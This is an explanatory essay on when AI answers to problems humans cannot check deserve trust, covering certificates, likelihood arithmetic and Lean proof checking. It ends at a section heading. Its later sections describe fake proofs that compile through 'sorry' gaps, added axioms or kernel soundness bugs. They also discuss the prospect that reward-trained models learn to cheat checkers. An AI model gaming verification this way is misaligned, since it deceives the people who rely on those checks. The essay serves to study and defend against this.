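# Trusting AI answers to problems no human can currently check

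## When is an answer beyond human checking, and what could still justify trusting it?

People can check most answers from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A programmer can run the code, for example, and a reader can follow the link. By 2026, though, these systems were also settling open problems in mathematics and doing jobs too large for anyone to go over by hand. In both cases, an informed person can read the answer and still not know whether it is correct. An answer is currently uncheckable if no person can now confirm or refute it by examining it, though a tool, a test or later knowledge may do so.

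People can have grounds for trusting an answer that they have not followed themselves. A computer can check a proof step by step, and an experiment can test a prediction. A system may have a long record of being right, several systems may agree, or another AI system may review the work. People may also write the answer down and wait for better evidence. An answer can be beyond human checking for different reasons, and which of these methods helps depends on the reason. Some answers are hard to find but quick to confirm. Others could be confirmed, but only with tools, time or money that nobody has yet committed. For some questions, nobody knows what would count as confirmation.

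### Hard to find, quick to confirm

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point, and wherever that determinant is not zero, points close together go to different places. The Jacobian conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse, so that no two points, however far apart, land on the same spot. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the company's model Claude Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote it out on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With the variables renamed, the map sends (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

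$$(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)$$

$$y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)$$

$$2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

This map refutes the conjecture because its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows school algebra can confirm that the three points land together. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, xy is −3/2, so 1+xy and 4+3xy both equal −1/2, and the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The determinant takes longer to check by hand, but Quantum Calculus's *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of code for the algebra program Mathematica that verify the example. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it in the proof assistant Isabelle, software that checks every step of a proof written as code. Their entry has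 the same date as the announcement.

Tao judged it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. The map has degree seven, the degree of its first and highest component. For a general map of that degree, the determinant can have degree as high as 18, and some 1,300 coefficients must all vanish to leave a constant. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has only 360 to adjust.

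The other example comes from cryptography. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered cash to anyone who could recover the primes, according to Scientific American. The difficulty of recovering them protects messages encrypted with the RSA method. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) gives the two factors of a 270-digit number on that list, which he found with Claude on 19 September 2026. The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor working for a year), according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. Confirming the result takes one multiplication. Each factor has 135 digits, so multiplying them by hand would take about 18,000 single-digit products, while a computer can do it almost instantly.

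The two factors are a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer quick to confirm. The explicit map is likewise a certificate that the Jacobian conjecture is false. If Claude Fable had returned only the word "false", its answer would have been correct, but mathematicians would have had no way of knowing that. Whether people can check an answer therefore depends partly on what the system provides with it.

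### Why confirming is often easier than finding

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to search, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. But a computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs.

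NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly from scratch. Most computer scientists believe that NP is the larger class, which would mean that some problems have answers that can be checked quickly but that no algorithm can find quickly. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue of this claim, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for it, but the original question remains open.

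The advantage is also one-sided. A list of 300 mutual friends proves that such a group exists. If an AI system reports that no such group exists, there is no comparable list to check, and nobody knows a short certificate that would work for every network. Similarly, one map was enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture, but confirming it would have taken a proof covering every possible map.

Outside mathematics, the pattern holds loosely. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike (2023) called it a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. He pointed to sport, where spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play, and to software, where confirming a reported bug is much easier than finding it. He acknowledged that a reviewer who confirms every reported bug still does not know how many went unreported. He also gave exceptions, such as signatures,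 which are easier to write than to authenticate.

Translation is a more ordinary exception, because a person more or less has to translate a paragraph to verify its translation properly, as the blog post *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) points out. The same post describes extracting one number from a particular table in each of a million PDF files, where the tables have irregular names and some are only images of uneven quality. An AI model can do this, but to verify its output, a person would have to redo the job by opening each file, finding the table and reading off the number.

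### Confirmable at a price nobody has paid

Any literate person could check the million files, but at one minute per file it would take roughly eight years of full-time work. The answer is uncheckable only in the sense that nobody will pay for the check.

Someone who inspects 400 files at random and finds 360 correct numbers learns that about 90% of the output is right, but not which of the uninspected numbers are wrong. The consultant John D. Cook writes in *Automation and Validation* that work of that quality could be very valuable, provided there is a way to identify the other 10%. A better remedy than sampling would be to have the model return, with each number, a picture of the table with the relevant cell marked, so that a check would take seconds instead of a minute. This would not help with files in which the model reported no such table, since a picture cannot show that something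 is missing.

Mathematics had answers of this kind before AI. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) describes long, specialised proofs that few qualified referees are willing to read carefully. AI has made proofs even harder to read. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, on a question about prime numbers that dates from 1859, came as 17.4 million lines of code. No person will read that, though a proof assistant can process it.

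Developers often assign a second AI model, rather than more people, to check the first model's answer. *LLM’s Verification Problem* calls this circular when checking is nearly as hard as solving, because the second model then faces the same difficulty as the first. The objection is serious, but whether a particular reviewer model helps depends on its error rates, which people can measure on problems with known answers.

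### No known test

Leike gave economic policy as an example of a problem where he doubted that anyone has a good system for telling what is right, and money would not obviously help. A country that adopts a policy never sees what would have happened under the alternative. The policy's effects take years to appear and are mixed with the effects of other causes, and people who agree on every figure may still disagree about whether the policy succeeded. If an AI system recommended a tax reform and gave its reasons, economists could find mistakes in the reasons, but they could not say what observation would establish that the recommendation was correct.

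Advice about a tax reform can be wrong, because the reform affects employment and prices, whereas whether a poem is beautiful may have no objective answer. Bad advice can do great damage without leaving evidence that everyone would accept as proof that it was bad.

What humans can check changes over time. A question with no known test today may become testable when somebody invents an instrument or a formal definition, and a laborious check may become easy when somebody finds a certificate.

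### The answer, the process and the source

Someone deciding whether to believe an answer can look at the answer itself, the process that produced it, or its source. Sometimes the answer can be checked without relying on the other two, as with RSA-260, a smaller number on the same list as RSA-896. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported on 3 September 2026 that Eric Lu had announced its factors on X. Scientific American found that Lu had said very little about his method beyond a dubious remark, perhaps a joke, about "good old paper and pencil". The factors could still be checked by multiplying them together. An answer from an unpromising source can be checked too. Monash Lens, in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, described the post containing the Jacobian counterexample as very casual, but mathematicians could still confirm the counterexample.

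People can sometimes check the process that produced an answer even when they can't check the answer itself. If a model searches the million files by writing a program, an engineer can read the program once instead of reading a million results. This would reveal a rule that picks the wrong column, but not a smudged scan that the program misreads. If the model reads each page directly, there may be no program to inspect. A sound process makes a correct answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and a careless process can still produce one.

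Trust in a source is the most common kind and needs the least understanding. Computational Complexity raises the question of whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because air travel has a strong safety record. Passengers reasonably rely on the record, but a record covers only a particular kind of task. Soon after the Jacobian counterexample appeared, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found and asked whether he had a source for the claim, presumably because its training data ended before the announcement. A Claude model had just found the map that disproved the conjecture, but Claude's skill at mathematics was no reason to trust it on that week's news. Evaluating the map at three points and computing one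 determinant would have settled the matter without relying on any source.

### What a passed check is worth

Short of a certificate, a check leaves some doubt, and a little arithmetic shows how much. The base rate is the share of answers of a given kind that are correct before any check is made. Odds are another way of writing it: if one answer in five is right, the odds are 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the check passes right answers than wrong ones. The odds that an answer is right, once it has passed, follow from a single rule:

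$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it can be calculated directly from the posterior odds. As an example, we can apply checks of varying strictness to 1,000 answers, of which 200 are correct.

| Check | Right answers passed (of 200) | Wrong answers passed (of 800) | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
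|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 180 | 480 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Careful | 180 | 40 | 18 | 82% |
| Severe | 90 | 8 | 45 | 92% |

The lenient check passes nine in ten right answers, but also six in ten wrong ones. It therefore raises the odds that an answer is right only from 1:4 to 1.5:4, and nearly three-quarters of the answers it accepts are wrong. The severe check is better for anyone who has to act on an accepted answer, even though it rejects more than half of the right ones. The lenient check does reasonably well at rejecting answers, since only 20 of the 340 it turns down were right.

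A person who reads an AI answer for plausibility is often applying something close to the lenient check. Cook observes that AI results are plausible by construction, though not always correct. Training has pushed both right and wrong answers toward sounding right, so plausibility does little to distinguish them.

The base rate matters as much as the check. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are right, as might happen with very hard problems, the same careful check passes 18 right answers and 49 wrong ones, and its precision drops from 82% to 27%. Trust in a source affects the calculation because a good record on similar questions raises the prior odds. Examining the answer or the process then supplies the likelihood ratio. Multiplying out the full factors of RSA-896 passes every right pair and, barring slips in the arithmetic, no wrong one, so the ratio is large enough that the source hardly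 matters.

Partial checks are easier to fool. The factors of RSA-896 end in 919 and 489, and the product of those endings ends in 391, as RSA-896 does. Two large primes picked at random would pass this test about once in 400 tries, so its likelihood ratio against random guesses is about 400. Against someone who chose the final digits to fit, the ratio is 1, and passing is no evidence that the factors are right. A check's likelihood ratio therefore depends on the kind of wrong answer it is likely to meet, and an AI system trained to satisfy a check may produce exactly the wrong answers that pass.

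The ratio is hard to measure on tasks where nobody knows the right answers. Leike described a test in which someone plants a flaw in a real answer and evaluators see either the original or the flawed version, chosen at random. The rate at which they miss the flaw is an estimate of how often the check passes a wrong answer. A member of his audience objected that evaluators might learn to spot the tampering instead of the mistake, and Leike agreed that removing such clues could be difficult. He also noted that flaws planted by people may be too easy to find, in which case evaluators would do better on the test than against mistakes an AI system makes unprompted.

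## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

A machine-checked proof makes a general theorem checkable, roughly as two prime factors make a proposed factorization of RSA-896 checkable. The computer confirms only that one statement, written as code, follows from a few stated assumptions. It checks the steps from the assumptions to the statement, which is where human referees spend most of their effort. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the statement, the assumptions and the checking software.

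Even excellent mathematicians make mistakes in proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) recalls that Andrew Wiles's first proof, submitted in 1993, contained an error, which he repaired with his former student Richard Taylor. The version Wiles published in 1995 was about 129 pages long, relied on many earlier results and took months to verify.

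### How a proof assistant works

In a formal proof, every step is justified using the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that there are too many such steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use proof assistants. The most popular is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft.

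Everything in Lean begins with definitions. Zero is a natural number, and every natural number n has a successor, written here as S(n). So 1 is short for S(0), and 2 is short for S(S(0)). Two rules define addition:

$$m + 0 = m \qquad\qquad m + S(n) = S(m + n)$$

With these in place, someone can state and prove a theorem. The smallest example in LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* takes one line:

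```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The formal statement, which is the theorem written in code, comes after the name and the colon. The proof follows the `:=` sign. Here it is just `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which means that both sides are the same once worked out. The kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs, works them out. By the second rule, S(0) + S(0) is S(S(0) + 0), and by the first rule that is S(S(0)), which is 2. If the line had 3 in place of 2, the kernel would reject it.

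As overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* observes, a theorem in this form looks a lot like a function in an ordinary program, with the statement where a programmer would put a type. In most languages, a type is a kind of data, such as "whole number" or "text". In Lean, a statement is also a type, and its members are its proofs. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A false statement is a type with no members. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a piece of data has the type its author gave it, which is mechanical.

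Nobody writes long proofs at this level of detail. People or AI systems write short commands, which a part of Lean called the elaborator expands into a complete proof for the kernel to check. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator describes the elaborator as untrusted by design. The kernel should reject any invalid proof the elaborator produces, so it should not matter whether a professor or a language model wrote the commands.

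Lean has three standard axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another is a form of the axiom of choice, which gives a way to pick a member from any non-empty collection. The third lets equivalent things be treated as the same thing, as people do with 1/2 and 2/4. On top of these axioms, volunteers have built a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. An author who needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib without proving it again.

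Until recently, formal proofs were rare because they took so much work to write. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and formalising his proof took about 20 work-years. In autoformalisation, an AI system reads an ordinary paper and writes the formal proof. Hales says this became a practical tool in 2026. In September 2025, the company Math Inc.'s system still needed human help whenever it got stuck on the prime number theorem. A year later, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that one of its models had produced in 11 days.

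Now that there is so much AI-written Lean code, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has set out four questions that people should ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Buzzard's first example is a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In ordinary notation it reads:

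$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so Fermat's Last Theorem is false if it is stated for all natural numbers a, b and c. For example, setting all three to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Lean still accepts this version as a well-formed statement, but no proof of it will compile. The correct version requires a, b and c to be greater than zero. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, confirms that Anthropic's final theorem includes these conditions.

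This slip would do little harm to someone trying to prove the theorem, who would fail. It would do more harm if someone asked an AI system to prove or refute the faulty statement. The system could return a short, valid refutation, and a careless reader might announce that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Other slips make a statement too easy to prove. If the statement required n to be less than 0, which no natural number is, it would cover no cases and a trivial proof would compile.

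*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the intended statement. A university lecture, *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, calls this match with the intended meaning the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee. Someone has to read and understand the formal statement to check it.

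Checking the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a minute or two, because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, and none of the advanced number theory in the proof. Asher used one AI agent to compare selected intermediate results with the published papers and a second to challenge the first one's report. Some of the formal results were narrower than the published ones, and others used different definitions. These differences don't weaken the conclusion, since the intermediate results only have to be strong enough to reach it, but the formalisation doesn't show that every paper it draws on is correct.

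Other theorems take far more reading. The Hodge conjecture is a famous open problem in geometry, and Mathlib lacks several definitions needed to express it. According to Xena, a proposed formal statement submitted to a collection that Google DeepMind maintains depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, not counting any attempt at a proof.

The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists every one of them, including 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof. The file that states the theorem draws on over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that matter, and a specialist could read them in about 93 hours at a minute per line. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have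 carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

He thought that by far the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it. This argument has some force, though it sounds circular. If a mistake in one definition had put the wrong group on the list, the right group would be missing, the theorem would be false, and no proof should compile. But the proof is no evidence against a definition loose enough to admit groups it should exclude. That mistake would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would still compile.

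Authors can also overstate the meaning of a correct formal statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how, in November 2026, the website applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. No kernel could have caught this, because kernels check the Lean files, not the text of the pages.

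### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project means running all of it through Lean, including the kernel. Until someone does this, a file of Lean code is only a claimed proof. Compiling a short file takes seconds. Buzzard gives Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of the other extreme in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

The proof has over 13.4 million lines. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it before the announcement. He put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because code from an AI system could in principle delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled on that machine, but it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib, although it is only about five times the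 length.

The main argument covers prime exponents from 17 upwards. If the theorem holds for one exponent, it holds for every multiple of it, so apart from the exponent 4, only odd primes need a proof. An earlier formalisation by other mathematicians had already covered a class of primes that includes every odd prime below 37, so there was no gap.

Buzzard thought people learned essentially nothing mathematical from all this. He was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right, and most number theorists were even more sure. The previous section's rule for updating odds shows why the same check can matter much more for other claims. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Lean accepts right answers 10,000 times as often as wrong ones. If Lean accepted the proof of Fermat, Buzzard's odds would rise from 999:1 to about 10 million:1, which would change no decision. If it accepted a claim that started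 with a 1% chance of being right, that chance would rise to about 99%. The check may provide nearly all the reason to believe a surprising AI answer to an open problem, so flaws in the check matter more there.

The formalisation did show that an AI system could turn thousands of pages of difficult literature into checked code in less than two weeks. Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million for a related project, which also involves writing a document that lets people explore a modern proof. He didn't expect Anthropic to produce such a document.

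Few people have a machine like the one Buzzard borrowed, and the projects are growing. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, mentions a project with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. He writes that the current method of rechecking proofs with separate software does not scale to such sizes. So a project might compile on its owner's hardware, but very few outsiders could confirm it.

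Whether a proof compiles also depends on the version of Lean. When Artificial Wasteland reran its 26 files on the newest release, two no longer compiled. The site had to repair them, even though the mathematics hadn't changed.

### Does the code prove that statement?

Code can compile without proving the theorem its author claims it proves. The simplest way is to leave a gap. Lean lets an author write `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof, and processes the rest of the file with only a warning. An author can also add an axiom that asserts the hard part of the theorem. The kernel will accept what follows from it, because axioms don't require proof.

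People who claim to have solved famous problems in Lean often submit proofs that don't compile, change the problem's statement, or assume extra axioms. In a message on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) described a colleague's wish for a separate file for each open problem, so that anyone could paste a claimed solution into Lean's online editor and spot these elementary failures.

Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list also shows any gap marked `sorry`. It can expose a fake proof even when Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside the theorem, which mean that it has accepted the proof. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) showed a nonsensical proof of a few lines that earned its check marks by exploiting a fault in how Lean cuts up text. The fault lay outside the kernel's logic, and the list of axioms revealed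 the trick.

A longer list of axioms is not always a sign of trouble. Artificial Wasteland found that eight of its theorems relied on the axiom of choice under the newest Lean release, contrary to the site's pages. In the case it examined closely, Lean had proved a routine fact about whole numbers in a different way, which happened to use the axiom. The theorem meant the same as before, and the axiom of choice is one of Lean's three standard axioms.

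Lean's official guidance distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. As a precaution, it treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. Even without any intent to harm, a system that has learned to get proofs past Lean may find ways of doing so that an honest author would never try.

For such proofs, the guidance recommends a tool called comparator. A person first approves a short file containing the formal statement and its definitions. Comparator then confirms that the submitted code proves exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms, and it has the kernel check the proof again. Buzzard ran it on Anthropic's code, and the code passed. Of the 13.4 million lines, people then had to read only the statement, along with the few Mathlib definitions it depends on.

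### Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false. Anyone who can use such a bug to prove one false statement can make the checker accept any theorem, because anything follows from a contradiction. For example, if 0 equals 1, then multiplying both sides by any number shows that the number equals 0, so all numbers are equal and every equation holds.

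This happened in public in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with the help of AI, that contained no gaps marked `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. Lean's underlying logic was sound, and de Moura attributes the fault to a missing check in the kernel's code for one complicated kind of definition.

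The usual safeguards also failed. Comparator gave no protection, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). The disproof also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have Lean's bug but had another, which its maintainers had fixed only about a week earlier, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

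Around the same time, Patrick Hulin found another fault with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean developers fixed it on 22 July (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, 2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with his company's internal models and found more. The September release removed three more ways to prove a contradiction, and in one of those cases nanoda had accepted the false proof too (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, 2026). Other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs, including a number in Rocq and a few in Isabelle.

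Each of the Lean bugs could be triggered only by input that someone had built for that purpose. A mathematician writing ordinary proofs would have been very unlikely to trigger one by accident, so the bugs are little reason to doubt the older, human-written parts of Mathlib. They matter much more for a proof from an AI system, when nobody can vouch for how it was produced.

### Several checkers, and checkers with proofs

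The traditional defence is to check the proof again with different software. Lean can export a complete proof as data, and anyone can write a program that reads it. Breitner counts 36 such checkers in a public collection (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Since October, Lean has come with four extra kernels, and a single command runs a project through all of them, so a false proof now has to pass every one.

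Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubted that independent checkers help. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further bugs that Selsam had found by then. This answers only part of Paulson's objection, because people built these exploits to test the software. He may still be right that no checker has exposed a false theorem that mathematicians believed.

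A second checker adds more assurance when it is written independently of the first. Lean4lean, another of the extra kernels, had the same bug as the official kernel in July because its author had carried over the official kernel's treatment of the relevant definitions. Nanoda's author had written his own version, so the false proof needed a second, unrelated bug to pass Nanoda's check.

Paulson preferred a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated recursive definitions, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel. Systems such as HOL Light and Isabelle construct the same kinds of definition from a few basic principles, in code outside the kernel, where a programming mistake can't create a contradiction. Paulson compared this tedious work to breaking rocks. Lean's developers have since moved somewhat closer to this approach. They are simplifying the kernel's logic,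 and Joachim Breitner, one of the developers, has written a tool with Claude's help that builds Lean's complicated definitions from five very basic ones.

A checker can also come with a proof of its own correctness. Breitner first tried something less ambitious, a program that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical. He then supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker with a single proof that covers everything it accepts.

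The proof works by translating Lean's logic into set theory. Every type corresponds to a set, and everything of that type corresponds to a member of the set. The false statement corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of a contradiction, that proof would correspond to a member of the empty set, which has no members. De Moura writes that this rules out programming mistakes in the checker as a class. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. People used it, among other tools, to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

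This is somewhat circular, since the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. But the circularity could hide an error only if a bug in the official kernel had let through a false proof about con-leche in particular. People can also run that proof through the other checkers.

De Moura also points out that con-leche could go wrong if there is a bug in the compiler that turns it into a working program, or in the supporting code it runs on. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. The two programs depend on different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

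Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. De Moura is more wary in his posts, where he describes AI agents as very effective at finding vulnerabilities, including in the kernel. After the Collatz episode, his team began recruiting experts to look for more of them.

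Breitner's remark concerns what agents have chosen to do, while de Moura's concerns what they are able to do. Agents may come to do more of what they are able to. In a wager posted as *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, Max predicted that models would cheat in this way. He argued that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on proofs that a computer can check, and that training by reward keeps producing models that cheat. He added that it was unclear whether all the bugs OpenAI reported had come from deliberate searches. That is speculation, but the defence doesn't depend on who is right, because a verified checker should reject a false proof regardless of why it was produced.

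### What people still have to trust

Even if a proof passes on all four counts, the logic itself could be inconsistent. Con-leche's guarantee assumes that the set theory behind it contains no contradiction. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed that standard set theory can be translated into the kind of logic Lean uses, and that a version of that logic can be translated back if set theory also allows certain extremely large infinite sets. A contradiction in these foundations would damage far more than AI-written proofs, but few mathematicians worry about it.

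The computer itself deserves a little more doubt, because the hardware, the compilers and the routines for arithmetic on large numbers all have to work. Lean's September release will not build with older versions of GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, because their bugs could in rare cases make Lean's results unsound. Running several checkers on different machines reduces this risk. Readers who can't do that are relying on whoever ran the checks to have used current versions and the right files.

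The formal statement needs the most human attention, and AI may soon make it harder to read. Buzzard thinks Mathlib's definitions can be trusted because human experts have carefully reviewed them. Tau Ceti, the library whose definitions underlie the formal classification of finite simple groups, is AI-generated. It already has more than 3 million lines and is growing fast. As more theorems take their definitions from such libraries, a mathematician who wants to know what a checked theorem means will have to read thousands of lines that perhaps nobody has read before.

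## What happened when AI proofs arrived faster than people could read them?

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once, fewer than half of which included any Lean code. A mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code, with no readable paper. A startup released a proof about quantum computing that Lean had checked and experts had understood.

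### 722 papers in one day

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by a model it had not released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for many years. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the AI's proof had a Lean certificate, but that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the released proofs so far. Moshkovitz texted him that the proof felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

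OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 papers. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, lists repaired proofs and corrected statements among the changes, but also clearer assumptions and an updated citation, so the mathematics in some of the 14 may have been correct.

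Accounts of the release variously count papers, problems and theorems, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Outcome | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a reported result, out of those the model attempted | 372 of about 4,000 | Leech and colleagues |
| Problems OpenAI described as fully solved | 63% of 372 | Leech and colleagues |
| Problems with a complete Lean certificate | 42% of 372 | Leech and colleagues |
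| Papers with some Lean code | about 45% of 722 | Xena |
| Theorems whose Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem | about 38 of the 290 with code | Xena |
| Papers withdrawn | 3 of 722 | Retraction Watch |
| Papers revised | 14 of 722 | 金融界 |

The 38 theorems show that a paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Buzzard found that the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorem, and Buzzard suspected that the company had published before some of the formalisations were finished. A reader skimming a list of papers could easily miss the difference. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the computer science papers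 and related ones, puts a "Lean" badge beside each group of papers that has a formalisation. It also quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalised results "could have issues".

Even when the code proves the right theorem, it may follow a different argument from the paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof of another OpenAI result, about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, did not correspond to the written proof. In such a case the theorem can be right while the written proof is wrong, and anyone who studies the written proof is reading an argument that Lean never checked.

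Aaronson noted that, as of 20 November, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. The October release adds little to this pattern. About 397 of its papers had no Lean code, and a single sign error caused all three of their withdrawals. If the 325 papers with Lean code had contained such errors at the same rate, we would expect about 0.8 errors among them, and a 44% chance of none. The reason to trust the formalised results is the way Lean works, and the tally adds at most mild support. The small number of withdrawals is also weak evidence that the unformalised papers are right, because somebody has to read a paper closely to find a mistake in it.

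Mistakes can also spread between papers in such a release. One paper in the release, on whether an algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. Both were unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about it. Mathematicians usually build on one another's work after other people have had time to read it.

### Seventeen million lines and no paper

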